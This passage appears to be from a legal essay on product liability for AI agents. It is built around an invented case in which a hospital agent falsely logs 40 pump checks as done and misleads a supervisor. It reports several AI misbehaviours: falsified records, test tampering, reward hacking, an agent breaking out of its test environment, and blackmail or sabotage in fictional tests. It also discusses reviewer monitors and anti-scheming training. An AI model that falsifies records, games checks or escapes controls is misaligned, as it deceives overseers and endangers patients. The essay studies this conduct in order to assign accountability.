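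They also examined two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained on coding tasks where any accepted solution earned a reward. Both models had learned to tamper with the tests that checked their code. On neutral matters of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other. This finding is relevant to the pump-check example because the tasks had a similar weakness, in that they were scored on the outcome regardless of how the model reached it.

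The study has limits, most of which Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. The main result comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. The trend was weaker and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. Training a model on invented documents might also change it in unintended ways, and the researchers didn't measure whether OpenAI's published rules have a stronger influence than the grader. The study makes it plausible that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of fault, but it doesn't show that a particular product has it, so a claimant would still need an expert to test the model that the hospital bought.

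### Departure from the developer's published intentions

A claimant might try to avoid arguing about training by alleging a manufacturing defect instead. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly sets out how the company wants its models to behave, including that they should be honest. If a model deceives people, the claimant could say that it departs from its maker's plan. The 1998 Restatement, quoted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, gives this some support, because it defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's "intended design", even if the maker took all possible care. The claimant would then only have to compare the behaviour with the document, without weighing risks against benefits or proposing a better design.

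The argument probably fails in most cases, because the Model Spec is closer to a statement of aims than to a design. Suppose an engineer wants a bridge to carry 40 tonnes but draws one that can carry only 30, and the builders follow the drawings exactly. The bridge falls short of what the engineer intended because of a mistake in the drawings, so it has a design defect. A model's training plan, with its data, tasks and scoring rules, corresponds to the drawings. If the developer carried out the plan correctly and the model deceives people, the fault is in the plan.

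Every copy of the model has the same weights, which also suggests a design defect but doesn't prove one. If a factory used the wrong metal for a year, that year's products would be identical, but they would all have a manufacturing defect because the plan called for a different metal. Something similar can happen in training. OpenAI found that an early attempt to get round its controls came during a task that was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. If a bug had made the scoring program reward something different from what the engineers specified, a manufacturing claim would be reasonable, at least as an alternative to a design claim.

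If courts treated published aims as the design, developers that published detailed rules for their models would also, oddly, face more liability than those that published nothing. The Model Spec is more useful as evidence in a design claim, where it can show that the developer knew deception was a danger.

### Inferring a defect from the failure

Sometimes a claimant does not have to identify the defect. Under section 3 of the Restatement, a jury may infer that a product was defective when sold if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. Lawyers call this the malfunction doctrine. The article *Restatement Third, Torts* connects it with *res ipsa loquitur*, an older rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. Writing for a federal appeals court in a case about airbags that had allegedly gone off by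 themselves, Porter (2026) said that claimants typically use the doctrine when the product is lost or destroyed, or when direct evidence is unavailable for some other reason that is not their fault.

An AI agent usually leaves substantial evidence after an accident. Its weights still exist, and the harness may have logged every step. A judge could fairly ask why a claimant with access to this evidence still can't say what was wrong.

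Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021) describes a decision in which the court rejected the doctrine because the failure was a known risk of the product. Language models are known to make false statements, so a developer could also argue that a false statement is no sign of a defect. This argument is reasonable for a single wrong answer but less convincing for 40 false entries that all had the effect of closing a work order.

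### The Toyota litigation

The closest precedent for a software fault that nobody could find is the litigation over Toyota cars that allegedly accelerated by themselves. Toyota argued from the start that the claimants had not identified a defect. James Selna, a federal judge in California, was unpersuaded and in 2010 tentatively allowed owners to sue over their cars' lost value (Los Angeles Times, *Judge will allow Toyota lawsuit to proceed*, 2010). Toyota later settled the economic claims for about $1.6 billion (Claims Journal, 2013).

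The more important ruling came in October 2013, in an injury case under Georgia law. Ida St. John had stopped her 2005 Camry at a junction outside a school. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake, the car shot forward, and that braking had no effect. The car crossed the school grounds and hit a brick column. Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal.

Her experts had studied the software and could not name a specific fault that would have opened the throttle of a stationary car. They did find unusually complex code that departed from standards used by other carmakers, and they explained how such code could corrupt the car's memory, with unpredictable results. They also proposed two safer designs for the brakes. The software kept no record of its own failures, so a failure would have left no trace.

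Selna (2013), in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing*, refused Toyota's request for summary judgment on the design claim. No Georgia court had clearly decided whether a claimant could prove a design defect by circumstantial evidence, so he had to predict what the state's highest court would do. He relied on an earlier case in which a tyre blowout had destroyed the part that would have shown the defect, and concluded that Georgia would not require a claimant "to trace the untraceable". The manufacturing claim went no further because St. John's side was not pursuing it.

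The ruling allowed a jury to hear the design claim but did not establish that the Camry was defective. Selna also limited how vague a claimant could be. He barred testimony about one suspected bug because the experts could have tested it but had not. He also refused to admit a late report in which an expert claimed to have found the bug responsible. According to OC Weekly, he wrote that the claimants could not use the term "software defects" to introduce "an entirely new defect at this late date". A claimant who cannot name the exact fault must still say early on which parts of the system are alleged to be defective.

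This ruling would help the pump-check patient less than it first seems to. Selna wrote that if the Camry's software had been able to record its failures, the absence of a recorded failure would have supported Toyota. The hospital's agent did log its actions, so the patient has less excuse for being vague about the defect.

He also distinguished St. John's case from earlier ones in which the parties agreed that something had failed but disputed why. In one, a truck's brakes might have failed because of a defect, a bad repair or a heavy trailer, and the claimant had to rule out the other explanations. St. John's case was about whether the car had malfunctioned at all, and a jury could find that it had if it believed her. In the pump-check example nobody disputes that the entries were false, so it looks more like the truck case. The patient would have to address the hospital's part in what happened,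 including its instructions and its shortage of technicians. The malfunction doctrine is worth pleading as a fallback, but a specific design claim is safer.

### The objection that nobody chose the behaviour

People choose a design, but they rarely choose its bad results. A carmaker that puts a fuel tank where a rear collision will puncture it doesn't intend for anyone to burn, but a court can judge its choice of location by the foreseeable consequences. A developer similarly chooses what to reward, and the resulting weights are the design that it copies and sells. A court could judge that choice in the same way, even though a developer facing a design claim will say that nobody chose the behaviour.

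The objection is stronger when it is about foresight, because the Restatement's definition of a design defect covers only foreseeable risks, and the effects of training are harder to predict than those of moving a fuel tank. Whether a risk counts as foreseeable depends largely on how specifically a court describes it. Few engineers could have predicted that agents would set up an improvised message board, and OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". But OpenAI also described reward hacking as a long-standing problem, and cited its own work from a decade earlier, in which an agent learned to circle a boat-racing course collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. A developer that uses a scoring rule a model can easily cheat will therefore struggle to argue that cheating was unforeseeable.

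The argument will also get weaker with time. Ryan Calo told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent if someone sued it over the break-in, but later defendants could not. Proving that a company could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", he said. He was talking about agents that break out of tests, and his point would help plaintiffs less with a kind of misbehaviour nobody had yet reported.

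### The defect in the pump-check example

The patient would have a weak case that the defect lies in the system prompt, because the hospital wrote the prompt and the agent acted against its instruction to report missed checks. The patient also has no basis yet for challenging the decision to release the agent, because the example doesn't cover what the developer knew before the sale. Nothing suggests that training departed from the developer's plan, since the scoring program worked as its designers had set it up.

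That leaves the scoring rule, which scored the false record higher than an honest one, and the harness, which closed work orders on the agent's entry alone. The patient should challenge both, because the developer's main defence could defeat the claim about the scoring rule but not the one about the harness. If the jury accepts that the agent confused assigned checks with completed ones, the scoring rule may have had nothing to do with the injury. The harness would still be defective, since requiring a signature or a reading from the pump would have exposed an honest mistake as well as a deliberately false entry.

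The description of the defect must also be neither too broad nor too narrow. "The agent is dishonest" describes a behaviour but not its cause, while a claim that blames one line of the scoring program could fail if an expert showed that another line mattered more. The patient could claim that the developer trained the model with a scoring rule that rewarded a false record of a pump check as much as a true one, and sold it in a harness that closed work orders without a technician's signature or a reading from the pump. The patient could argue that these choices together allowed every copy of the agent to pass an unchecked pump as safe.

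## Choosing the test for a defect

The patient in the invented pump-check example can now say what was wrong with the agent, but the jury still needs a test for whether that flaw made the design defective. American courts mainly use two. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which California courts call the risk-benefit test, a product is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The choice of test affects what evidence the jury hears and, in some states, who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

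### Where the tests came from

The consumer-expectations test comes from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the American Law Institute published in 1965. The section made sellers liable for defective products that were "unreasonably dangerous". According to a comment, this meant more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, given what people commonly know about the product. The drafters wanted to protect sellers of things like butter and liquor, whose risks are well known. Sharkey points out that most cases at the time concerned manufacturing defects, for which the test works well, since everyone expects a bottle not to explode. It works less well for designs, because buyers often don't know how safe a design could have been.

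In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), decided by the Supreme Court of California, a construction worker named Ray Barker was lifting lumber on sloping ground with a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift. The load seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted at him to jump, and falling lumber hit him as he scrambled away. His experts testified that the loader needed stabilising arms, a seat belt and a roll bar. The maker's experts answered that a belt would have made it harder to escape. The trial judge told the jury to find a defect only if the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and the maker won.

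The court overturned the verdict, partly because jurors could have taken the instruction to mean that a danger users expect is never a defect. It had already held that a power mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though any buyer could see the hole. Under *Barker*, a claimant can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In weighing them, the jury may consider:

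- how serious the danger was;
- how likely it was;
- whether a safer design was feasible;
- what the safer design would have cost;
- what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users.

Sixteen years later, the Supreme Court of California limited the consumer-expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). Another car had skidded into Terri Soule's Camaro, and a wheel broke loose and crushed the floor under her feet. She blamed the design of a bracket and the frame, among other things. The court held that the jury should not have used consumer expectations, because ordinary drivers do not know how a car's frame should behave in an angled collision. It let her $1.65 million award stand because the mistake probably made no difference. The court reserved the test for cases in which users' everyday experience is enough to show that a design fell below minimum safety, such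 as when a car explodes while idling at a stoplight. In such cases, the maker may not defend itself with expert evidence about the design's risks and benefits.

The 1998 Restatement went further by requiring a claimant, under section 2(b), to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Consumer expectations can still be relevant, but are no longer a separate test for most designs. Sharkey considers section 2(b) especially demanding and reports that courts have not widely adopted it. In practice, many states still require evidence of a safer design, either because of a statute or because it is hard to show that a risk was excessive without it.

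### How the states divide

In every version below, the claimant also has to prove that the defect caused the injury.

| Version | What the claimant proves about the design | What the maker proves |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | The product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect | Nothing |
| Risk-benefit in California | Only that the design caused the injury | The design's benefits outweigh its risks |
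| Risk-utility in its usual form | The design's risks outweigh its benefits | Nothing |
| Section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement | A reasonable alternative would have reduced foreseeable risks, and the product was not reasonably safe without it | Nothing |
| Negligence | The maker did not take reasonable care over the design | Nothing |

In 1994 the Supreme Court of California listed Hawaii, Arizona, Ohio and Illinois among the states that let claimants use either test. General Motors cited Michigan and Texas as states that had rejected the consumer expectations test, and Michigan had adopted a pure negligence rule. Some of these states have since changed their rules. A state can accept both tests without moving the burden of proof to the maker.

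California shifted the burden of proof to the maker because the evidence about alternative designs is mostly technical and held by the maker. General Motors argued in *Soule* that this forced it to prove a negative, and an industry group added that modern discovery gives claimants the documents they need. The court rejected both arguments, saying that a maker does not have to prove its design was the safest possible and that discovery does not remove the maker's technical advantage. That advantage is even greater with AI, since a claimant can rarely afford to retrain the model.

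The patient would still have to show that the design caused the injury before the burden of proof shifted to the developer. So even in California, the developer could blame the false entries on confusion rather than on its scoring rule.

### Whether people expect an AI agent to be truthful

The patient's lawyers would want the consumer-expectations test because it keeps out most of the developer's evidence about trade-offs. They would argue that when a maintenance system reports that 60 pumps have passed, anyone who has used a checklist expects that someone checked 60 pumps. Jurors do not need to understand language models to see that the agent fell short of that. Experts might have to explain what produced the false entries, but *Soule* permits expert evidence about causes under this test. The patient would not have to prove deception, because 40 checks that never happened would fall short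 of a hospital's expectations whether the agent was deceptive or confused.

An earlier California case, *Akers v. Kelly*, also helps the patient. A dockboard, a spring-loaded plate that bridges the gap between a loading dock and a truck, flew apart and injured a worker nearby. Few jurors know anything about dockboards, but the appeal court, in a passage quoted in *Soule*, thought a juror could reasonably say, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that."

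The developer would rely on the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Mallory Harcourt left a door open and the key fob inside her four-day-old Tesla, which had no start button. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car into gear and drove it into her, breaking her leg and pelvis. She argued that people expect a two-year-old to be unable to drive a car. The court accepted that this may be true but held that a surprising injury is not enough, since almost every injury from a product is unexpected. It also noted she had not clearly identified a safety feature that people expect and the car lacked.

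The developer could say much the same about honesty. People may expect software to tell the truth about its work, but they also know that language models make mistakes. Agents that run maintenance programmes are new, and users may not yet share minimum expectations about what one should do when two of three technicians are off sick.

*Harcourt* is a serious obstacle, but the patient's case is stronger than the plaintiff's in that case. A toddler misused the car, whereas the hospital used the agent for the job it had bought it to do. The patient can also point out that a familiar feature, the technician's signature, was missing. In *Campbell v. General Motors*, another California case, a bus passenger who fell on a sharp turn needed only her own testimony and photographs showing that there was no grab bar within reach of her seat. A missing signature is nearly as easy to understand. The scoring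 rule is more like the bracket in Soule's Camaro, so the patient would do better to use the consumer-expectations test for the harness and the risk-utility test for the training.

Another difficulty is that the patient never used the agent. California has allowed bystanders to bring strict-liability claims since 1969, but a court may still ask what the product's users expected. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, criticises a federal appeals court for rejecting a claim over a fertiliser bomb because the claimant could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan thinks the court should have considered the injured person's expectations instead.

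The point may not matter much here, because the hospital's staff and the patient both wanted working pumps. *Soule* suggests that if a product has only specialised users, the court may hear expert evidence about what those users expect. An expert on hospital equipment checks could therefore tell the jury what supervisors assume when a record shows that a pump has passed.

A Californian judge could reasonably decide this either way, though *Harcourt* makes a refusal somewhat more likely. The patient should therefore plead both tests. Harcourt dropped the risk-benefit test before trial, and the jury never got to decide whether the car was defective, although the trial judge said she "may be right" that it was.

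### Weighing the agent's risks and benefits

The likelihood of harm concerns every copy of the product, not only the one that hurt the claimant. Here it depends on how often hospitals are short of technicians, how often the agent then makes false entries, and how often an unchecked pump is dangerous. Suppose that one in every 1,000 unchecked pumps seriously injures a patient. A day with 40 false entries would then cause 0.04 serious injuries on average. If 500 hospitals used the agent and each had one such day a year, the developer should expect about 20 serious injuries a year. The gravity of the harm is hard to dispute, since a faulty morphine pump can kill.

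Under *Barker*, the jury weighs the benefits of the challenged design, though the developer will want credit for everything useful that the agent does, including the hours it saves on scheduling. A harness that required a technician's signature would keep nearly all of the scheduling benefit, so the relevant benefit is the small one of letting the agent close a work order without waiting for that signature. The scoring rule's main benefit was probably that it was cheap to run, because a program can easily check whether a record is complete.

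Many courts also consider whether users could have avoided the danger by being careful, a factor on a list that the scholar John Wade published in 1973. Deception may matter more to this factor than to any other in the comparison. The patient could do nothing. The supervisor took the obvious precaution of asking the agent whether technicians had checked every pump, but its false answer made that precaution useless. The developer could fairly reply that the hospital should have inspected a few pumps itself, but that argument is weaker if the developer sold the agent as a way to keep track of checks.

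The last factors are the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. In many states, the patient would need an expert to address them. A change that prevents one accident can cause others. For example, an agent penalised heavily for false completions might leave a check open even though it had been done, and nurses could then be short of safe pumps. At least in California, the developer would have to show that this risk was real, and requiring a signature seems unlikely to cause it.

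Some lawyers doubt that this comparison suits AI. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that developers may say no specific piece of programming produced a given output. Ramakrishnan worries that, because a model's weights are "discovered rather than designed", asking jurors about an alternative design may confuse them when the real complaint is that the developer tested too little. He is probably right about complaints of too little testing, which belong in a negligence claim. But the pump-check patient objects to a scoring rule and a closing function, both of which people chose.

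### What the developer should have foreseen

Courts generally ask whether a company should have foreseen the kind of harm that happened, not the exact sequence of events. The developer will probably argue that it never imagined its agent inventing 40 pump checks and then misleading a supervisor, but liability does not require it to have foreseen those details. *Soule* reflects this in its description of superseding cause, a defence that applies when an independent later event produces harm far beyond the kind and degree that the defendant should have foreseen. An injury from a pump that a record wrongly showed as safe does not fit that description, because the record is kept to prevent such injuries.

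It is harder to say how precisely the developer should have foreseen the agent's behaviour. "Models make mistakes" is too general to help an engineer much, and nobody could have predicted that "the agent will invent 40 checks if two technicians are ill". A sensible court would choose a description such as "a model will make false entries if they score as well as true ones", which is specific enough to suggest a precaution. A developer that foresaw this could have changed the scoring rule or required a signature.

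Published work shows that developers knew about this kind of behaviour, but its date matters. OpenAI's decade-old example of the boat-racing agent would be relevant to almost any agent now on sale. The study by Højmark and colleagues, with its test of false reports to a regulator, is much closer to the pump-check case, but it came out only in July 2026. It is therefore weak evidence of what the developer of an older product could have known, unless that developer is OpenAI, which took part in the study.

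A claimant would rather have the defendant's own test results from before the sale. National Law Review predicts that the plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases will seek internal safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It also says that "We couldn't have known" is no longer a winnable argument. That seems too strong, because each claimant has to show that the particular kind of risk was foreseeable. A developer could know that models exploit scoring rules without knowing that a chatbot's flattery might feed a user's delusions.

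A developer's safety report can help either side. If it describes a model that claimed to have finished work it had not done, it is strong evidence that the developer foresaw false maintenance records. If it also describes a serious attempt to fix the problem, it may help show that the developer took care. Ramakrishnan warns that such records can also expose a company to punitive damages, and that this gives companies a reason not to look for problems. Ignorance is not a complete defence, though, because a negligence claim covers what the developer should have known, and failing to test may itself be careless.

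### The state-of-the-art argument

A developer may also make what lawyers call the state-of-the-art argument, that its product was as safe as anyone knew how to make it at the time of sale. The developer may mean that nobody knew about the danger, or that people knew but had no practical way to prevent it.

In a negligence case, the jury judges the company by what a reasonable company would have known and done at the time, so the company can defend itself by showing that it met that standard. Evidence that competitors did the same thing helps the company but is not conclusive, since a whole industry can be careless.

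Under strict liability in California, *Barker* lets the jury judge the design in "hindsight", so a maker can lose even if it took every reasonable precaution and did not know about the danger. But the state's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, refers to the feasibility of a safer design "at the time of manufacture". Jurors may use what people have since learned about the risk, but they should not blame the maker for failing to use technology that did not yet exist. The 1998 Restatement covers only foreseeable risks, so in states that follow it a developer could also argue in its defence that it could not have known about the danger.

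In the pump-check case, the argument fails for the harness in every state, because technicians were signing for their work long before computers existed. The argument is more promising for the training. If the developer could show that models of that generation made false entries under every scoring rule then available, a jury might reasonably conclude that no better training method was feasible. The patient could still ask why the developer let such a model close safety checks by itself.

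### Whether strict liability is a good idea for AI

Sharkey is the best-known advocate of product liability for AI. One of her main reasons is that lawsuits produce information about risks. Drug trials include a limited number of people, so some dangers appear only after a drug goes on sale. The threat of lawsuits gives the drug's maker a reason to keep looking for them, and she thinks AI developers need a similar incentive. She would combine product liability with safety review before release, and sees lawsuits as a way to manage the risks until regulators know enough to write good rules.

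Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers, but he is predicting what judges will do, not disputing Sharkey's argument. He told Axios that negligence law could still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Negligence is difficult for claimants to prove, however, because the industry has few settled norms about what reasonable care involves. A judge who shared Calo's doubts could also avoid strict liability without saying so, by refusing to apply the consumer-expectations test and leaving the jury to weigh risks against benefits.

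Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis of liability for general-purpose models. Such models benefit many people who never pay the developer, but under a general rule of strict liability the developer would pay for all the harm they did. It might therefore hold back models that society would be better off having. His example is a freely available model that is good at hacking, which might help defenders more than attackers. Negligence also covers models that a company never sells.

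He would still make negligence easier to prove. A claimant could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model violated a clear safety expectation or did something that would be a serious legal wrong for a human. The pump-check patient would have a good chance of qualifying, because a technician who knowingly signed for 40 checks that never happened would be guilty of serious misconduct.

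Ramakrishnan also thinks that no form of liability after the event is adequate for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Such liability discourages developers from investigating dangers that hardly anyone else can investigate. It also gives them too little incentive to prevent a disaster so large that they could never pay for the damage, and a developer facing ruin might take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks beforehand, with independent experts checking their work. In a 2024 newspaper article he had argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but he changed his mind as dangerous capabilities began to emerge.

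Sharkey and Ramakrishnan both want regulation before release, but they disagree most sharply about information. Lawsuits bring out documents that a company already has, but the prospect of lawsuits can discourage it from creating them. Sharkey's drug example depends partly on a regulator that requires companies to run trials before they sell a drug. No American regulator has comparable power over AI models, so Ramakrishnan's concern seems more serious for now. That concern supports regulation much more than it supports rejecting the pump-check patient's claim, which involves one injury, two identifiable design choices and a sum the developer could presumably afford.

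## Showing that a safer design was available

To win a design claim in many states, the patient in the invented pump-check example must show both that the agent was dangerous and that the developer could have sold a reasonable alternative design. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) warns that proving the alternative can be a huge burden for the victim of an AI system, and sometimes an impossible one. The burden depends a good deal on which part of the system the claimant wants to change. An expert with access to the harness could add a signature requirement and test it fairly cheaply, but changing the training would be more expensive.

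### What the claimant has to prove

States word the requirement differently. In general, the claimant has to show that the alternative:

- was feasible when the defendant sold the product;
- would have reduced the risk that injured the claimant;
- would have kept the product useful at an acceptable cost;
- would not have created new dangers as great as those it removed.

A design can be feasible even if nobody has built it. A Texas statute counts a design as feasible if a maker could have built it with existing or reasonably achievable scientific knowledge. Under a comment to the 1998 Restatement, expert testimony can be enough without a prototype if it shows that a company could practically have adopted the design at the time of sale. The best evidence will often come from the developer's other products, since a company will struggle to argue that a safeguard was impractical if it was already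 using that safeguard elsewhere.

The alternative design can also be imperfect. A seat belt that saves most drivers is safer than no seat belt, and an agent that occasionally falsifies records may be a safer design than one that often does.

The safer alternative has to be a change to the product. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) gives algorithms audited for race and gender bias as an example of a reasonable alternative. An audit alone does not change the product, so a claimant relying on this example would have to say what the audit would have found and what the developer would then have altered.

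Some claims don't require proof that a safer design was available. In California, the patient could use the consumer-expectations test, or prove that the design caused the injury, and the developer would then have to justify the design. The Restatement also makes an exception for products that are so dangerous and of so little use that no reasonable company would sell them, such as a toy gun that fires pellets hard enough to injure children. Courts rarely apply this exception, and an agent that saves a hospital hours of scheduling would be far too useful to qualify.

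*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that strict liability, without any proof of fault, is still a viable option for AI systems. A court that applied it would have no reason to ask whether a safer design was available, but most courts have declined to apply it to the designs of other complex products. The patient will probably have to prove that a safer design was available.

### Changing the permissions and adding an independent check

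The patient's simplest proposal is to change the harness but not the model. The agent could not close a work order until the harness had received a technician's signature or a reading sent by the pump. This would limit what the agent can do by itself and check its entries against something it did not write.

A check by the agent itself would be much weaker. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a law blog post about chatbots that defame people, suggests that a program could automatically recheck its own output. The post describes how GPT-4 accused a law professor of plagiarism, then withdrew the accusation when asked for more detail. The pump agent had a similar chance to correct itself when the supervisor asked whether technicians had checked every pump, but it repeated the false answer. Rechecking may catch a random error,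 but it is unlikely to help if the falsehood serves the outcome the system is pursuing or if the system is relying on its own mistaken record.

The same post cites *Gonzalez v. Autoliv*, a 2007 California case in which a manufacturer's failure to consider a particular kind of injury could be used as evidence of a design defect. If discovery showed that the pump agent's developer had never considered false maintenance records, the developer would struggle to argue that it had good reasons for leaving out the signature.

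A second AI model could also review the agent's actions, as OpenAI offers in Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer checks actions that need elevated permissions before the harness carries them out, and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI tested this on recorded runs from the Hugging Face incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

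A reviewer of this kind might never have examined the false pump checks, because writing to the maintenance record was an ordinary permission that the agent needed for its job. Even if the reviewer had examined every entry, the record would have looked plausible unless the reviewer also had data from the pumps or on the number of technicians at work. The signature requirement is the better proposal because it supplies the missing information.

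### Changing the instructions

Instructions are the easiest thing to change, and OpenAI has reported that changing them together with the harness can greatly reduce unwanted behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created an evaluation that measures how readily a model breaks into computer systems outside its task while attempting the same hacking test. With ChatGPT's harness and system prompt, this tendency could fall more than 100-fold. The technical report gives a similar result for Codex, where the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the lightweight, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

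These results are good evidence that a safer design was feasible, because OpenAI was already giving its customers these safeguards when its research agents broke out without them. The size of the effect is less certain. OpenAI describes the Codex experiments as preliminary and says only that the rate "can" fall this far. It also gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, and a fall from 50% to 0.5% would matter far more than a fall from 1% to 0.01%. Since OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, nobody can tell how much the wording contributed. The effect may also differ for writing a false maintenance entry, which is very different from hacking into a computer system.

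The finding would also be of little use to someone injured by a product that already had the safeguards, because that person would have to propose a safer design than OpenAI's production harness.

In the pump-check example, new instructions alone look like a weak alternative because the hospital had already told the agent to report missed checks. An expert could test stronger wording quickly, and the developer could have built it into every copy, but the patient would have to explain why the agent would follow the stronger instruction after ignoring the first.

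### Changing the training

The patient also challenges the scoring rule. The obvious alternative is to award a point only when a simulated technician has checked the pump, which the simulation could presumably track. This would probably cost the developer very little. Proving how the change would have affected the finished model is much harder, because the only direct test is to retrain it. Published experiments give some idea of how far training can reduce deception.

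OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study with Apollo Research. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Across 26 evaluations that other researchers had built independently of the training, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

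The improvement was much smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. These conversations included prompts that might lead the chatbot to say it had finished a task when it had not, so they more closely resemble a false pump check. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two results differently and does not fully understand why the second improvement was smaller. The models may have behaved better in the 26 evaluations because they recognised them as tests.

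A developer could use the second result to argue that in 2025 nobody knew how to train this behaviour away. The patient could reply that the training still reduced the risk, because it more than halved the behaviour. OpenAI also reported training GPT-5, released in August 2025, to acknowledge its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large. Checking 60 pumps with one technician is such a task, so a developer that sold its agent after that date would find it harder to argue that the approach was unknown.

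Training against deception could also teach a model to hide it better, and OpenAI notes that such a model looks the same from the outside as one that has stopped deceiving. The problem is smaller in the pump-check example because an expert who replays a day's orders knows which pumps nobody checked, and can spot a false entry however well the agent conceals it.

The details of the training make a large difference. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model that misbehaved in 22% of a set of fictional tests. The tests gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers compared several kinds of extra training:

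| Extra training | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite of each answer to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

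A claimant who proposes "more honesty training" would need an expert to specify the training examples and how the developer should have prepared them, because leaving out one editing step removed most of the benefit. A judge could reasonably doubt a predicted improvement that nobody had measured.

Kutasov and colleagues also traced much of the misbehaviour to a gap in Anthropic's earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. Adding descriptions of tools to those conversations brought a small but significant improvement, even though the model never needed the tools. This finding could help a person injured by an agent show that a safer design was available, if the developer's safety training had covered only chatbot conversations.

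However, the researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training tasks encourage cheating. Good examples might therefore have achieved little while the pump agent's scoring rule stayed in place, so the patient would do better to propose replacing the rule.

An improvement in one setting may not carry over to another. In the same study, training on situations close to the tests improved the test results but not the model's conduct in a broader audit, whereas the advice conversations improved both. Lindsey (2026), writing for another team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic, reporting that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found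 a few methods that carried over and several that did not. But an expert who relies on tests about blackmail to predict how a retrained agent would handle pump checks is guessing, so the patient needs results from maintenance work.

Such results may now cost less to get. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to correct ten known faults, including deception. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single high-end chip. The best methods largely preserved the model's general abilities and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

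A model that one chip can retrain in half an hour is presumably much smaller than a leading commercial one. The ten faults also had public benchmarks to train against, but pump checks have none. The patient's expert would still need the developer's weights, probably under a court order to keep them confidential. Even so, the developer of a product sold after the study came out would find it harder to argue that looking for a fix would have taken years of research.

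### Using another model, or not selling the agent for this work

The patient could point to a safer agent instead of redesigning this one. A safer competitor that was already on sale is persuasive evidence because it shows that the design worked and that customers would pay for it. An expert could test a rival's model by running it in the same harness on the same orders.

The rival would have to do better at this task, and its maker's reputation for safety would not prove that it does. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists the lab's findings on different models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsifies data and pretends to have completed tasks, "as with other models". If most models on the market do this, the patient may not find a clearly safer one.

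A later model from the same developer is harder to use as evidence. It might falsify less because of a training method invented after the sale, in which case the developer could not have sold it earlier. But if the main difference is a scoring rule that any engineer could have written at the time of the sale, the later model is good evidence that a safer design was available. The patient would need the developer's training records to tell which explanation is correct.

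The patient could also argue that nobody should use a language model for this work. Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) make a similar argument about legal research in *When the Tool Breaks*. They start from a case in which a federal appeals court removed a lawyer who had admitted that CoCounsel, an AI tool sold by Thomson Reuters, had fabricated quotations. In their view, choosing a generative system for such high-stakes work is a design defect if a feasible alternative would never fabricate anything.

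Courts tend to resist alternatives that turn one product into another. In *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995), the Supreme Court of Texas observed that a motorcycle would be safer with two more wheels and a cab, but would no longer be a motorcycle. The pump agent's developer would argue that the hospital wanted an agent, and that ordinary scheduling software is a different product. The patient can avoid this dispute by proposing an agent that needs a signature to close an order, since that is still an agent.

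### Comparing costs and savings in the pump-check example

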